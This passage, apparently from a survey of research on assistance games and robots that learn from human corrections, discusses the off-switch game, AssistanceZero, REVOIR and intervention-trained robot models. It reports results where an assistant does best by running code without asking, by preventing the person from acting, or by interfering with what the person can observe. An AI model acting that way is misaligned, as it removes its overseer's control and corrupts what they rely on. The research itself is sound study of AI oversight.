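The proposed solution is for the robot to consider why the person chose this move instead of another. Someone who wanted the second shape would have done better to put the block on top, which is unambiguous, so a block at the side suggests the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning restores the person's control in games where a single move can settle the goal. The reasoning assumes more about people than ordinary reward inference does, and earlier researchers doubted that it would work with people who don't choose their moves to teach. Lazarski and Fernández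 Fisac argue that it makes the robot more responsive to people in any case.

Deference can also weaken when each side knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code that would delete files on a person's computer. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations of version and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

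| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without revealing the kind of code, the person should approve only on version 2.0, and the pair averages 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair averages 1.75. The best joint strategy therefore includes bypassing the person, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

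If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could approve only the two good combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that one side can safely make every decision if the other can pass on everything it has observed. But giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the assistant defer less. A slightly better log therefore doesn't guarantee more control for someone supervising a software agent.

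### Systems that stay uncertain while they act

The off-switch game is a small assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested assistance games on a much larger scale, in a version of the building game Minecraft. The person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, and the assistant has to work out from the person's actions what to build. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

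An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method barely helped the simulated player, apparently because most of its early guesses were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses those predictions to choose the assistant's move.

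With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper reduced them only to 241. Sixteen people then built the same house alone, with each AI assistant, and with an expert human. They rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 out of 5 for helpfulness, AssistanceZero 3.1, and the human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

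Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Ideally, a robot would generalise from any physical correction in this way, applying one change to the rest of the task without the person having to explain.

The results also depended on the simulated players used in training. Assistants trained with near-optimal players did worst when paired with other simulated players. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of real players. Assuming that people are almost rational can therefore make an assistant less useful, even if it plans well.

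The experiment tested how well the assistant helped players more than how well they could control it. Players had no off switch, the goal was assigned, and a wrong block took one action to remove. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that one of their training variants, which rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, could give it an incentive to prevent the person from acting so that it could do the work instead.

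One argument for assistance games is that they remove the assistant's incentive to deceive, because the reward depends on the person's real goal rather than on a rating. The argument is weaker when the person sees only part of the situation. Garber and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which an assistant in such a game sometimes does best by interfering with what the person can observe.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a text assistant that decides when to ask the user a question. It writes down several guesses about what the user wants, simulates how the user would answer, and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user.

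On a benchmark of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask for less clarification when given more reasoning effort. Language models played all the users, and the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize a correction. Acting first is reasonable for a trivia question, but a feeding robot can't rely on being corrected after it puts a spoon in the wrong place.

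Such systems also face theoretical limits. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who repeatedly play the same kind of game. Its algorithms approach about 63% of the value of the best joint strategy, and guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the bound on the shortfall per round from that 63% level shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a system that starts with information about people could learn much faster.

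### Knowing what the system has learned

A supervisor can check what a system has learned only if that information is in a form they understand. A list of weights is exact, but "−0.05 for uprightness" means little to someone who doesn't know how the robot measures uprightness or what the other weights are. Watching the robot improve isn't enough either, since participants in the first push study found the learning robot no easier to anticipate.

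Preferences are easier to check when they are written in plain language. CIPHER stores them as short descriptions, FEAST summarises each change it makes, and REVOIR writes its guesses about the user as sentences, each with a score. A user who reads "wants bullet points" can see at once if it is wrong. But people may prefer a new description that is no more accurate than the one it replaces, as some did in the film experiment by Wojtowicz and colleagues.

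A decision tree is closer than a summary to what the robot will do. Someone can follow the branches for "approaching the user" and find the speed, which a summary might leave out. The occupational therapists in the Pittsburgh study approved of such trees, though no robot ran them. For a building task, a picture may be better than a tree or a summary. AssistanceZero's network assigns a probability to each kind of block at each position, so a designer could show the player the predicted house before the assistant builds it.

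Asking people to predict what a system will do next would test more directly whether they understand it, but neither the film experiment nor the therapists' review included such a test. Researchers could show one group the weights, another a summary and a third the tree, then ask each group where the robot would carry the coffee after someone moved the laptop. The test would need unfamiliar situations like this one, because a wrongly learned preference may not show in familiar ones.

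### Large robot models trained on interventions

The newest robot models have no short list of weights to inspect. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, builds vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its paper *π∗0.6* (2025) describes Recap, a training method that uses human interventions on a large scale. The company summarizes it in three steps: people demonstrate a task, they correct the robot while it works, and the robot then improves from its own attempts.

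Recap estimates how much better or worse each action was than expected and trains the model to use that estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, it more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. Amin and colleagues (2026) report in the version presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference that the robot folded varied laundry in real homes for hours. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the corrections contributed.

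The people who intervene are experts who operate the robot remotely rather than pushing its arm, and the laundry isn't theirs. Their corrections are good evidence of how to recover a dropped shirt, but weaker evidence of how a particular household likes its shirts folded. The arrangement also relies on people who know the robot well to notice errors, so its results may not apply to an owner who is cooking dinner in the next room.

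Interventions can also measure progress. In early 2026, Physical Intelligence reported results with Weave, which supplies laundry-folding robots. Adding Weave's data to the model's initial training cut interventions per load of laundry by 50%. A lower count could mean that the robot makes fewer mistakes or that people catch fewer of them. Fewer mistakes is the more likely explanation here, because repeated missed grasps also fell by 42%. However, missed grasps are easy to see, and a robot could improve on both measures while folding every shirt in a way its owner dislikes.
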